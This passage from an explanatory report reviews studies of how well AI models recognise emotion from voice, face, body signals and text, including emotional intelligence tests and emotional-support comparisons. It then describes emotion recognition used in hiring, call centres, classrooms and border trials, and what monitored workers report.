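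On the acted clips, the best model (Qwen 3 Omni) reached a correlation of 0.715 with the human ratings, so its ratings accounted for about 51% of the variation in them. For the politicians in parliament, the best model (Gemini 3 Flash) reached a correlation of 0.456, so its ratings accounted for about 21%.

Several obvious explanations account for little of the drop. Correcting for disagreement among the human raters raises the correlations to 0.83 and 0.50, which leaves the gap as wide as before. Masking the images and removing background noise did not consistently help. Ratings of the politicians varied slightly less than ratings of the actors, but by the standard formula this would lower a correlation of 0.715 only to about 0.66. Some of the gap may arise because the first group of raters judged the intensity of an emotion and the second judged arousal.

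Even on acted clips, the best model estimated individual ratings only slightly more accurately than a program that gave every clip the average rating. The model's typical error was 0.134 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the program's would have been 0.145.

The models did better at comparing groups. Like the human ratings, their scores tended to show that opposition politicians were more aroused than those in government. But comparing men and women would be risky, because in parliament, four of the five models in Licht's bias analysis scored women's arousal higher relative to men's than the human raters did, by about 0.03 on the same scale.

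### Whether the models listen to tone

The words in a clip can reveal the emotion, so a high score doesn't show that a model used the voice. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces LISTEN, a benchmark for distinguishing models' use of the words from their use of the voice. It has 7,939 multiple-choice questions in four conditions. In the first, actors say neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" in various emotional tones, so only the voice can reveal the answer. In the second, the words and tone agree. In the third, they conflict, as in sarcastic lines from television shows. The fourth has laughs, sighs and other sounds without words.

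The table shows the accuracy of the two models with the best overall scores when they received audio without a transcript.

| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-Omni | Always giving the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words, emotional tone | 34.9% | 29.3% | 16.9% |
| Words and tone agree | 37.6% | 42.4% | 26.5% |
| Words and tone conflict | 36.9% | 37.4% | 39.0% |
| Sounds without words | 15.7% | 21.0% | 32.6% |

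The first row shows that the models got some information from tone. But they answered "neutral" far too often when the words were neutral or there were none. On laughs and sighs, all five models that could process audio did worse than a program that always gave the same answer. When words and tone agreed, hearing the voice added little. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 38.8% from the transcript alone and 40.2% from the transcript and audio together.

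On the sarcastic lines, the models mostly answered "ridicule" or "frustration", regardless of the labeled emotion. They seem to have detected the sarcasm but failed to identify the feeling behind it.

Chen and colleagues conclude that such models mostly transcribe speech instead of listening to it. That fairly describes how heavily the models relied on words, but the first row shows that they also made some use of tone. The benchmark's clips average 3.5 seconds and come without context, so some may be hard for anyone, and there are no human scores for comparison. The models also date from 2025.

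Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, measured how much words and tone conflicted in existing recordings instead of constructing conflicts. For each clip, they averaged published ratings of the words' valence, arousal and dominance, and used a speech model to estimate the same three values from the sound. They measured the disagreement as the distance, d, between the two resulting points in three-dimensional space.

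To turn distances into probabilities, they fitted two overlapping bell curves to them, one for clips with small distances and one for clips with large ones:

conflict score = w₂·N₂(d) ÷ (w₁·N₁(d) + w₂·N₂(d))

N₁ and N₂ are the heights of the small-distance and large-distance curves at d, and w₁ and w₂ are the shares of clips that belong to each. A score near 1 means the clip almost certainly belongs to the conflicting group. The correlation between the scores and human judgements of conflict ranged from 0.58 to 0.65, but each collection had only two raters, who agreed only moderately with each other.

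The researchers then tested whether the score predicted mistakes by OpenAI's GPT-audio when the model had both the transcript and the sound. For each standard deviation increase in the score, the odds of a mistake rose by 25% for acted sentences, 15% for lines from the sitcom *Friends* and 20% for unscripted opinion videos. These effects are modest. If a model misjudges 40% of clips, a 20% rise in the odds means it misjudges about 44%.

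Jing and Laban argue that the model detects the tone but has trouble reconciling it with the words. Their evidence is mixed. On the opinion videos, the score predicted mistakes just as well when the model had only the transcript and could not have detected any conflict, so some high-scoring clips may just have unusual wording. The effect on the *Friends* lines also disappeared when they calculated the score with a different speech model, and two other audio language models showed no clear effect on either set of clips.

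With the more detailed of two prompts, adding sound raised GPT-audio's accuracy on the acted sentences from 81% to 91%, but lowered it on the *Friends* lines from 61% to 54%. Tone should have helped with the *Friends* lines, because in 24% of those where words and tone conflicted, the voice indicated the right emotion and the transcript the wrong one. A line like "Oh, that's so Monica" can be affectionate or sarcastic depending on how someone says it.

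A system with this weakness could easily interpret the worker's "no problem" literally. But even detecting his flat tone would not reveal whether he was angry, tired or just a quiet speaker.

### Combining voice, face and scene

Combining signals works well when they all come from the person in question. The MER baseline that scored 82 on people who were speaking used sound, words and picture together, while the best voice features alone scored 76.5, pictures 65.3 and words 54.6. (These are weighted F1 scores out of 100, which average the F1 for each emotion according to how common the emotion is.)

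Lian and colleagues trained their models on 9,395 clips of people speaking, where the voice is the best clue, and then applied them to 574 clips of people listening, where the sound and words come from the other person in the conversation. On the listening clips, a model using only pictures scored 58.9, and adding sound and words lowered the score to between 55 and 57. Some of the drop from speakers to listeners may be due to the new material, because the speaker scores come from cross-validation on the training clips. But the picture-only model lost only six points, while the best voice model fell from 76.5 to 35.3.

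This matters for any product that analyses meetings, since most people in a meeting are listening most of the time. If a manager cheerfully announces weekend shifts, for example, the audio contains the manager's voice, and a system that combines signals carelessly could attribute the manager's good mood to the staff.

A system may also lose one of its signals, for example because of a mask, bad lighting or a muted microphone. *Face Is Not All You Need* (Jia, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests this with the MIME benchmark, using 2,000 video clips, seven emotions and seven multimodal models. When details of the face were degraded, Gemini 3.1 Flash had a weighted F1 of 49.8 with sound and 37.3 without it. Qwen3.5-27B fell further, from 46.8 to 30.8. Jia and colleagues conclude that sound compensates for an unreliable face.

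That is plausible, but other results from the same benchmark don't fit it. With the face intact, Gemini scored higher without sound (51.3) than with it (44.8). When the degradation was severe enough to obscure the structure of the face, removing the sound lowered Gemini's score by less than three points and raised that of another model, Qwen3.5-Plus, by ten. The conditions appear to use different clips, so the clips in some conditions may be easier than those in others. To isolate the effect of sound, researchers would have to test the same clips with and without it.

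General multimodal models often recognise emotion better from faces than from voices. *Emotion Across Speech and Faces* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models with a choice of five emotions, so guessing would score 20%. The models scored 49% to 64% on photographs of faces and 27% to 37% on podcast speech. The two sets of labels may differ in quality, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

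The researchers also looked for units in the models that were most active for a particular emotion. In one model, Gemma 4, switching off such units, 0.5% of the total, lowered its accuracy at recognizing that emotion in faces from 60% to 35% on average. Switching off the same number at random had almost no effect. Units they found using faces also affected the recognition of emotion in voices, and vice versa. The models therefore seem to represent an angry face and an angry voice partly in the same way. Their trouble with voices may come from how they process sound before it reaches these shared units.

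E3mo-Bench, by Gao, Jia and colleagues (2026), compares 16 models on 2,524 videos. Some questions are about the emotion a person on screen expresses, and others are about the emotion a video evokes in viewers. Guessing would score about 40% on the multiple-choice questions.

On expressed emotion, the best model without sound scored 62.4%, slightly above the 61.4% of the best model with sound. On evoked emotion, a model with sound had the highest score, 60.1%, perhaps because music and background noise affect how viewers feel. Models that received only audio scored 44% at best, but they date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what newer ones could do. Most of the models did worse at comparing two videos than at answering questions about one. GPT-5.4 reached 70% on single videos of expressed emotion, while no model exceeded 55% on pairs.

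Gao and colleagues also had models rate expressed emotion on scales. The rank correlation between human ratings and those from Qwen3-Omni, the best single model overall, was 0.77 for valence, 0.65 for arousal and 0.53 for dominance. So valence is no harder than arousal when a model has the face and words as well as the voice. When the researchers had five models compare clips in pairs and pooled their answers, the correlation rose to 0.73 for arousal and 0.61 for dominance but fell to 0.73 for valence. These are good scores, but most of the people in the clips are actors in films and television shows, and Licht's results suggest that the models would do worse on people who aren't performing.

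### Signals from the body

Heart rate, sweating and brain activity are harder to control than a smile, so display rules should affect them less, but they are still hard to match to particular emotions. A 2018 meta-analysis of laboratory studies by Erika Siegel and colleagues found that bodily responses such as heart rate varied so much within each emotion that no emotion had a distinctive pattern. A fast pulse can come from fear, excitement or climbing stairs. In the MER joystick task, the best baseline using only the brain's electrical activity was off by 0.26 on valence and 0.25 on arousal. A program that always answered 0.5 would do about as well if the ratings were evenly spread. Adding near-infrared measurements of blood flow reduced the errors by only 0.03 and 0.05. That is a modest gain, given that each person must wear a cap with 64 electrodes and a set of light sensors, which record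 far more than a smartwatch does.

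## What language models understand about emotion

Text has no tone of voice or facial expression, so a program that infers emotion from it has to rely on the words and the events they describe. Early sentiment analysis programs counted positive and negative words from lists. This works for "I'm thrilled" but not for "They gave my desk to the new hire", which contains no emotion words.

Developers later trained classifiers on texts that annotators had labelled. Researchers now often ask a general large language model (LLM) instead. In *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms*, GPT-3.5 rated how positive and how negative people's written answers were, on scales from 0 to 10. Averaged over nine answers per person, its scores correlated at 0.96 with those of human raters. Specialised classifiers still did better on some labelling tasks. In *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual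 psychological text analysis*, several versions of GPT identified offensive posts in English and Turkish with F1 scores between 0.71 and 0.76, while the best specialised classifiers reached about 0.83.

Unlike a word count, an LLM can also infer an emotion from a situation. It might suggest that the person who lost the desk feels hurt or resentful. Psychologists already had tests for this ability in people.

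### Five tests of emotional intelligence

Emotional intelligence is the ability to recognise, understand and manage one's own emotions and other people's. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (2025), Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro gave five emotional intelligence tests to six models: ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times in December 2024 and January 2025. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people.

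In one item from the Situational Test of Emotion Understanding (STEU), an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace. Test-takers choose whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The correct answers come from appraisal theory, and here the answer is relief because something unpleasant has ended.

The stories in another test, GEMOK-Blends, are longer and include clues about thoughts, bodily sensations and behaviour. In one, Rachel is at a concert by her favourite band. Her heart beats faster and she wishes the moment could last forever. The options include "happiness and pleasure" and "joy and happiness", so someone could understand how Rachel feels and still answer incorrectly because of vocabulary.

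The other three tests are about how to handle emotions. In one item, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before the test-taker has a meeting.

| Test | What test-takers choose | Basis of the answer key | Guessing | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | The likeliest of five emotions, or an emotion's likeliest cause | Appraisal theory | 20% | 60% | 78% |
| GEMOK-Blends | The pair of emotions that fits a story | Research on the signs of each emotion | 20% | 67% | 85% |
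| STEM | The most effective of four actions for someone who is upset | Expert judgement | 25% | 52% | 78% |
| GECo Regulation | The two of four thoughts they would have | Research on coping | 50% | 56% | 86% |
| GECo Management | What they would do about someone else's emotion, from five actions | Conflict management theory | 20% | 45% | 75% |

Schlegel and colleagues took the human averages from the tests' original validation studies and did not test people alongside the models. Those studies used groups of 112 to 200 people. Most were university students, but the GEMOK-Blends group were paid online workers. If scores follow a bell curve, about one person in six in the GEMOK-Blends group did at least as well as the average model, and about one in 12 in the STEU group.

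The gap between models and people is widest, at 30 points, on the two GECo tests. People taking these tests say what they would think or do, so those who admit they would brood over a setback lose points, while the models had instructions to pick the correct option. The gap is 18 points on the STEU and GEMOK-Blends, which are the most relevant to emotion recognition because the task is to infer someone else's emotion.

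In the second part of the study, the researchers gave ChatGPT-4 the correct answers to the questions it had got wrong, then had it write a new version of each test, including the answer key. To check for copying, 434 people compared the new scenarios with the old ones and found no close match for 88% of the new ones. Another 467 people, split into five groups, then each took the old and new versions of one test.

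The two versions were about equally difficult on average, with people scoring 62% on the originals and 63% on the new ones, but individual tests differed widely. The new STEM was easier, with people scoring 93% on it and 69% on a short form of the original. The new GEMOK-Blends was harder, with scores of 47% on the new version and 68% on the original. Few people chose the "correct" answers to some of the new GEMOK-Blends questions. These questions may be hard, or ChatGPT-4 may have got the answers wrong.

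The new tests were about as clear and realistic as the originals, and people's scores on the two versions correlated at 0.46. Scores on the originals correlated slightly more strongly with scores on other tests of emotional intelligence (0.32 against 0.24), but the difference could be due to chance. Schlegel and colleagues conclude that a model can draft such a test but that people still need to try it out and remove the bad questions.

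This part of the study also provides a more recent human baseline. Participants scored 62% on the original tests, two of them in short form, versus 56% in the main comparison. The models would still be well ahead, but the size of their lead depends partly on which people they are compared with.

### Newer models

Newer models have replaced all six of those tested. *The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on the STEU, leaving out nine of its 42 questions because reviewers thought the answers might reasonably differ between people from different backgrounds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.9% (30 out of 33), well above the 78% average in the earlier study, although removing debatable questions probably raised the score.

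In *NICE*, Qi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared more recent models with people. Test-takers read a social situation set in China and rank three possible responses from best to worst. They get credit only if their whole ranking matches the experts', so guessing would score about 17%. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus averaged 75.1%, while 14 Chinese adults with a university education averaged 70.4%. The best model, Gemini, scored 78.8%. Claude scored 71.0%, about the same as the people.

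The models' large lead over people on the older tests doesn't carry over to every test of social skill. Their lead is smaller on NICE, but NICE covers social norms and learning from feedback as well as emotion, so the difference doesn't mean that people are catching up. The models were consistently weak at communication, particularly at handling longer conversations and nonverbal cues.

### Skill that varies with the task

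A person who is good at naming emotions may still be bad at comforting a friend. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split in nine models from 2025. Its benchmark, FACET, has 480 items in Chinese and English. Some items have a correct answer, such as naming an emotion, predicting a reaction or judging how serious a crisis is. In others, the model has an emotional conversation, and judges compare it with another model's. The researchers used these comparisons to calculate Elo ratings, a method from chess that gives more points for beating a strong opponent than a weak one.

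| Model | Correct answers, Chinese | Correct answers, English | Conversation rank, Chinese | Conversation rank, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.3% | 57.4% | 3rd | 7th |
| GPT-5 | 63.0% | 53.8% | 9th | 8th |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 54.2% | 49.7% | 1st | 5th |
| Kimi K2 | 51.8% | 46.9% | 2nd | 1st |

GPT-5 had the second-best score on the questions with correct answers but was last or nearly last in conversation. In English, it won only 1.4% of its decided comparisons with Kimi K2. In one test conversation, a woman had cooked an anniversary dinner, but her husband came home late without a gift, although he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. Doubao responded to the contrast that had hurt her. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings and then gave her a structured list of options. However, it came second in English at helping users regulate their emotions.

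All nine models did worse on hidden emotions than on apparent ones. In English, GPT-5's score fell from 60% to 32%, and no model scored above 38% on hidden emotions. In one scene, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without explaining why, and the colleague asks whether he has any specific suggestions. Most models described the colleague as aggrieved, while the correct answer was aversion or dissatisfaction. Lv and colleagues think the models mistook restrained resistance for passive hurt. But a person in that position could easily feel both, so some of the errors may be disagreements over wording.

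Models also differed widely in how well they judged a crisis. In Chinese, Gemini was right in 77% of cases and GLM-4.5 in 34%. Most models tended to overestimate the danger when the signals conflicted. For example, several gave a higher risk rating to a user who complained of work stress but was looking forward to a holiday.

Lv and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences teaches models to sound empathetic without connecting that tone to an understanding of the situation. That may be true, but they compared finished models that differ in many ways, so they cannot tell which part of the training is responsible.

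Psychologists similarly distinguish cognitive empathy, which is understanding what another person feels, from affective empathy, which is sharing the feeling. *Heartificial Intelligence* (Williams and Rosman, 2025) found that LLMs outperformed people, including psychology students, on tests of cognitive empathy but scored lower on affective empathy. The lower score is hard to interpret because statements about one's own emotional life presuppose inner experience and a stable self, as *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) points out about a similar questionnaire.

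### People and models giving emotional support

*HEART* (2026) compares people and models on the same supportive conversations. The researchers took 300 dialogues in which someone describes a problem, such as grief or exhaustion from parenting, and removed the supporter's last message. For each dialogue, 16 models and three people from a pool of 12 each wrote a replacement. Human raters then compared pairs of replies without knowing who or what had written them.

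When raters compared a model's reply with a person's, they preferred the model's in 46.8% of cases and the person's in 35.8%, with the rest tied. Eight models ranked above the best human writer. The second-ranked model, Polaris 4.0, is made by Hippocratic AI, where some of the study's authors work.

The result again depends on which people are compared with the models. The original supporters' messages, also written by people, came last, below the weakest model's. So the two groups of human writers differed more from each other than the best human did from the best model.

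Models relied more on reassurance and encouragement, while people used a wider range of strategies. In 20 dialogues where the person seeking help was angry or resistant, people were more likely than models to acknowledge the tension or set a boundary, and the leading models lost their advantage over the average human. Twenty dialogues are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that constant warmth is less effective with someone who rejects it.

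HEART ranked GPT-5 first, well ahead of Kimi K2. Although this seems to contradict FACET, the two studies largely agree about GPT-5's strengths and weaknesses. Both found it comparatively weak at sounding natural, and in HEART it scored highest on responding to the details of the situation and staying within the task. HEART's ranking relies at least partly on language models as judges, whose scoring instructions favour concrete next steps. How models rank for emotional support therefore depends a lot on the judging criteria.

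HEART measured how empathetic a message seemed to an onlooker, not whether it helped the person or correctly identified their feelings. People may also have lost because of how they write. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 people offered support to an LLM that played someone with realistic troubles. They reported feeling empathy but often failed to express it in their messages. Personalised coaching from an LLM helped, which suggests that part of the problem was expression.

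### Objections to the tests

Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the models' scores. The STEM and STEU questions have long been available online, so models could have gained an unfair advantage from seeing discussions of the answers. But they did just as well on the GECo Regulation test, whose questions are under copyright. After adjusting for guessing, they scored about 72% on that test, 73% on the STEU and 71% on the STEM.

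*Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) addressed the objection more directly by using a teamwork test with an unpublished answer key, which the chatbots could hardly have memorised. For each of 12 situations, test-takers choose the best and worst of four actions, which 109 experts had rated. On a scale from −24 to +24, 276 applicants for pilot training averaged 14.2, while five chatbots averaged between 13.9 and 19.4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest.

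The chatbots also shared mistakes. In one situation, none of the five identified the best action in any of their ten attempts, although 59% of the applicants did. Checking one chatbot's answer against others may therefore not help much.

Memorisation could still matter in a weaker form if models have learned the usual style of such questions. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which many open models failed social reasoning tasks after trivial changes, and urges caution in interpreting high scores on structured tests.

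Multiple-choice questions are also easier than real conversations because the correct answer is always among the options. GPT-5's results on FACET illustrate how serious this limitation is. But models do well on some tests where they have to write their own answers. *The Emotional Intelligence of the GPT-4 Large Language Model* (Vzorin, Bukinich and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier study in which ChatGPT wrote about how fictional characters would feel. It scored 2.8 standard deviations above the human average, and 4.3 a month later. However, the scoring rewards detailed and nuanced descriptions, which chatbots produce easily.

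Another objection is that most emotional intelligence tests, according to Vzorin and colleagues, treat the average human response as the correct one. A high score on such a test means agreeing with the majority, and someone with unusual insight can lose points for it. An LLM trained on the writing of millions of people should be good at predicting what the majority would choose. Even so, on one well-known test whose scales have a human average of 100, GPT-4 scored 117 to 128 for understanding emotions but only 85 to 88 for using emotions to help with thinking.

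The five tests that Schlegel and colleagues used take their correct answers from experts or theories instead of a majority vote. This answers part of the objection, but the theories are disputed. If emotions vary as much as Barrett's theory predicts, many of the STEU's questions have no single correct answer. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* describes a study in which people reviewed an LLM's "wrong" answers on the STEU and found some reasonable. The tests also come from Australia and Switzerland, so they reward knowledge of Western norms.

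These objections make the exact scores less meaningful, but they don't explain away the models' ability, because the models do well on many different tests, including one whose answer key is secret.

### What this person feels now

All these tests measure knowledge of what people typically feel. An LLM given a description of the meeting about weekend shifts would probably infer that the worker who said "no problem" was annoyed, because most people would be. That inference could well be more accurate than one from a system that detects his smile. But he may have meant what he said because he needs the overtime pay.

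Information about a user can make models less accurate. Fang and colleagues also gave the STEU to models that had a profile of the user in memory. The questions were about fictional characters, so the user's background was irrelevant. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score still fell from 90.9% to 80.1% with profiles of wealthy, well-connected users and to 77.4% with profiles of disadvantaged ones. Accuracy changed significantly in 11 of the 15 models, usually for the worse. The models seem to have confused the user's circumstances with the character's.

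Few studies compare a model's estimate of a writer's emotion with the writer's own report, although this is the obvious test of whether it can recover an individual's emotion from text. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that ranked first of 25 in a competition to predict writers' ratings of their own emotions. American service workers had answered "How are you feeling?" over several two-week periods and rated their valence and arousal each time. GPT-5 received examples of texts with their ratings and then estimated the ratings for new texts. Its estimates correlated with the writers' ratings at 0.67 for valence and 0.55 for arousal.

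These results are much better than those El-Tawil and colleagues found for speech. But the service workers were answering a direct question about their feelings, and almost half of the texts were lists of feeling words. In most real uses, people are writing about something else and may not want to reveal how they feel. The system's success with arousal also came largely from writers whose earlier texts and ratings it had been given, so it may have depended on having data about the individual.

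In another part of the competition, systems had to predict how a person's ratings would change from one entry to the next. Past ratings were more useful for this than what the person had written. A simple formula based only on the latest rating reached correlations of 0.62 for valence and 0.67 for arousal, and adding information from the text reduced these to 0.43 and 0.41. The winning system used no text either. The formula probably works because people tend to return to their usual mood, so an unusually good day is likely to precede a worse one.

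Unlike the competition, the study of social media posts by Li and colleagues compared models with human readers. The models outscored even readers from the writers' own demographic groups, but only because they found more of the emotions that writers had chosen (50%, compared with 29% for the readers). When models or readers said that an emotion was present, both were right only 38% of the time. For sadness and grief, the readers did as well as the models or better.

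Some posts contained too little information for anyone to identify the writer's emotions reliably. One writer introduced a pet dove called Toki, added a smiley face, and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. Others chose "neutral" for posts that sounded emotional. Labat and colleagues found similar mismatches in customer service chats, where annotators read some messages as neutral although the customers who wrote them reported being annoyed. A more capable model might notice subtler clues, but it could not identify a feeling when the text contained no clues to it.

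### Three meanings of "superhuman"

Language models do better than the average person on most of the tests of emotion knowledge above, and this may be what people mean when they call AI superhuman at reading emotion. The evidence does not show that models outperform the most perceptive people, or that they will use the knowledge well in a conversation.

They may also mean that a model predicts observers' labels better than another observer would. This is possible in principle, because a model can learn the average opinion of many annotators, while each person has only their own. So far, most evidence shows that models are about as good as people. In HEART, language models agreed with human raters about which reply was better in 78.7% of comparisons, and human raters agreed with one another in 79.5%. GPT-3.5's sentiment scores correlated strongly with human ones (0.96), but they cover only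 how positive or negative a text is. On photographs of faces, the specialised model UEmo-D1 did about as well as people.

The strongest meaning is that a machine identifies what a person feels more accurately than other people can. Only the social media study comes close to testing this with text. Its models outperformed the human readers, but they were older models with low accuracy, and the labels only approximated what the writers felt. The readers were also strangers to the writers. A friend or partner would be a much tougher comparison, and none of these studies included one.

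## Where emotion recognition is used, and what it does to the people read

Employers, schools and border agencies started using emotion recognition long before anyone had shown that software could tell what a particular person feels. Most of them don't need it to read emotion better than a friend or partner would. A manager with 500 call-centre agents can't listen to every call, so the manager would get new information even from software that judged emotion slightly worse than a stranger. The effect on the people monitored depends largely on who receives the output and what power the recipient has over them.

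### Job interviews

HireVue, an American company, sells software for video interviews. Applicants record answers to set questions, the software scores them, and a recruiter sees the scores. The software used to analyse applicants' faces as well as their words. EPIC (2021), a US privacy group, quotes the company as claiming that its tools could measure "emotional intelligence", "psychological traits" and "social aptitudes". Inferring lasting traits like these from a face raises the same problems of validity as inferring passing feelings. EPIC complained to the Federal Trade Commission in 2019 that the tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias.

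According to *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* (Maurer, 2021), HireVue stopped analysing faces in March 2020 and announced the change the following January. Zuloaga (2021) explained in the announcement, *Industry leadership*, that language analysis had improved so much that non-verbal data no longer added significant predictive power. Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) puts the gain from non-verbal data at just 4%, even for jobs dealing with customers, where a friendly face should matter most, and reports that the company was responding partly to criticism. Both explanations are plausible, since a controversial feature is easier to give up when it adds little.

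HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* describes what replaced it. Software transcribes each answer, a language model converts the transcript into numbers, and another model turns those numbers into a score for a competency such as adaptability. The system ignores facial expressions, body language and tone of voice. The scoring model was trained on experts' ratings of earlier answers, so it predicts how an expert would rate an answer, which may differ from how well the applicant would do the job.

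Analyzing only words still carries risks. The American Civil Liberties Union alleges that HireVue and its client Intuit denied a promotion to a deaf employee, whose rejection email advised her to "practice active listening". Both companies dispute the claims, according to The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows*.

Zuloaga hoped that dropping visual analysis would become an industry standard, but other companies still sell such analysis. Imentiv AI, a Californian start-up, offers to infer candidates' emotions from their faces and voices, according to The Irish Times' *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026). Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings* reports that automated interviews became so common in South Korea that job coaches had their clients rehearse them.

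Nazanin Andalibi, who studies emotion recognition at the University of Michigan, summarises interviews with 14 American job seekers in *Emotion AI will not fix the workplace* (Interactions, 2025). All had experienced job interviews that used the technology. They worried about inaccurate inferences, about who would get the data, and about systems that might expect women to smile more. Some felt they had to display emotion in unnatural ways. The only thing they liked was being able to record their answers remotely at a convenient time, which doesn't require AI.

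### Call centres and offices

Ellen Cushing tried the emotion recognition tool MorphCast during a meeting with her boss, according to The Decoder's summary of her 2026 feature in *The Atlantic*. MorphCast rated her as mostly "amused", "determined" and "interested", and occasionally "impatient". The table lists MorphCast and other workplace tools described in The Decoder's summary and Tech Brew's *Workplace surveillance gets an emotional upgrade*.

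| Tool | What it senses | What it does with the reading | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetLife's call-centre software | Energy, pace and tone of agents' voices | Shows tired-sounding agents a coffee cup on screen | In use for years |
| Burger King's "Patty" headset | Conversations between staff and customers | Rates the worker's friendliness | Pilot in 2026 |
| Aware | Employees' Slack messages | Reports "sentiment and toxicity" to the employer | On sale |
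| MorphCast | Faces in video meetings | Labels participants' emotions in real time | On sale |
| Framery's office chair | Heart rate and breathing | Estimates nervousness | Tested |

Showing a coffee cup icon only to the agent is a fairly mild intervention. Using the same reading in a performance review is more serious. Some call-centre products also analyse the customer. Budapest Bank, for example, used one to decide which dissatisfied callers to ring back first, until Hungary's data protection authority fined it.

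Wearables can monitor employees away from their desks. ITPro's *Workplace monitoring* describes a trial of a badge from the company Humanyze at Deloitte, parts of Britain's National Health Service, a high-street bank and a retailer. The badge, worn around the neck, tracked employees' location and movement and estimated their stress from their tone of voice. About 90% of workers opted in, but some may have done so reluctantly, because refusing an employer's request can feel risky.

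Nobody seems to know how many people work under such systems. Estimates of the market differ so much that they can't be measuring the same thing. Andalibi's article cites a forecast of $446.6 billion by 2032, while the forecast in *The Atlantic* is $9 billion by 2030. *The Irish Times* reports that nearly two-thirds of large American companies monitor employees in some way, but that figure includes keystroke logging and location tracking, which needn't involve emotion.

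### Classrooms

In 2018, according to press reports, a secondary school in Hangzhou, China, installed cameras that scanned students' faces about every 30 seconds. Software from the surveillance company Hikvision classified their expressions and behaviour and alerted the teacher when a student seemed inattentive.

Attention is hard for emotion recognition to measure because a classifier can mistake concentration for anger or disgust, as the robot experiment by Dragut and colleagues suggested. A student working hard on a problem could easily get a worse score than one who is smiling at the teacher but not paying attention.

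Schools have monitored teachers too. One American teacher told researchers that during remote lessons, software analysed her tone of voice and facial expressions as part of her performance metrics. She learned to control both, partly to hide from her employer that she disagreed with an automated lesson plan. Managers told teachers they weren't expressing themselves "the right way" and warned them that they might not be rehired.

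### What monitored workers report

The teacher was one of 15 American workers interviewed in 2021 for *Emotion AI at Work* (Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi, 2023). Each interview lasted about 90 minutes. Six of the workers knew that their employers used emotion recognition. The other nine imagined that their existing workplace monitoring, such as security cameras, could also infer their feelings.

A customer service worker said that when the software rated her as not "perky" enough, she got a whispered prompt to smile more. She found this exhausting. Sociologists call producing or suppressing feelings for a job "emotional labour", and service workers did plenty of it before computers. But software can check for it on every call, while a human supervisor listens to only a few.

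Workers also used emotional labour to protect their privacy, putting on the expected emotion so that the employer wouldn't learn the real one. The worker in the earlier example, who smiles and says that weekend shifts are no problem, would have good reason to smile harder if he knew a camera was scoring him. An employer who installs the system to find out how staff feel may therefore be measuring how well they pretend.

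Some participants described severe consequences. A healthcare aide said that monitoring had picked up a colleague's negative emotions, which were related to a pregnancy she hadn't yet disclosed. The colleague felt forced to reveal the pregnancy to explain herself. Her employer told her to improve or quit, and she eventually left. At a call centre that monitored workers through webcams, management began to doubt whether one employee could do the job after a review suggested he was dissatisfied. Staff there had signed a consent form, but believed they would have lost their jobs if they had refused.

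More accurate software wouldn't have helped in these cases. The pregnant woman's negative emotions were apparently real, and an accurate reading could harm her as easily as a false one. Inaccuracy adds a separate risk. A production supervisor in the study said people often thought she was upset when she was happy, and she expected software to make the same mistake.

These accounts come from six monitored workers, so they show what can happen but not how often. They are also self-reports, and workers may not know exactly what the software inferred or how much it influenced a manager.

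*Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* (Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues, 2023) analysed written answers from 395 American adults. Most were chosen to match the population by age, sex and ethnicity, and the researchers added more people of colour, transgender and non-binary people, and people with experience of mental illness. Participants first read about potentially beneficial uses, such as improving wellbeing, and then described the benefits and risks they would expect for themselves. About 32% saw no benefit.

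Those who saw benefits also had many concerns. People expected that they would have to fake emotions, that employers might hold a mental health condition against them, or that they would want to quit. One participant with several health conditions thought that just knowing about the analysis would harm their mental health, according to an article by the University of Michigan School of Information. These are predictions, and people might adapt to monitoring or find it worse than they expected. In a separate Pew Research Center survey, about 70% of respondents opposed emotion recognition at work, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, in *На роботі можуть стежити за кожною вашою реакцією* (2026).

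To find out whether monitoring makes people more stressed or less productive, researchers would have to compare similar workers with and without it, which neither study did. Vendors' claims that monitoring improves performance need the same test, and Roemmich and colleagues note that the scientific evidence for them is weak.

### Border and police trials

iBorderCtrl was an EU-funded research project that ran from 2016 to 2019, with pilots in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Travellers answered questions from an animated border guard through a webcam before their journey. Software analysed small movements of the face for signs of lying and produced a risk score, which human border guards could use to decide whom to check more thoroughly. Lying is not an emotion, but the method assumed that it produces a recognisable pattern on the face, much as basic emotion theory assumes for anger or fear.

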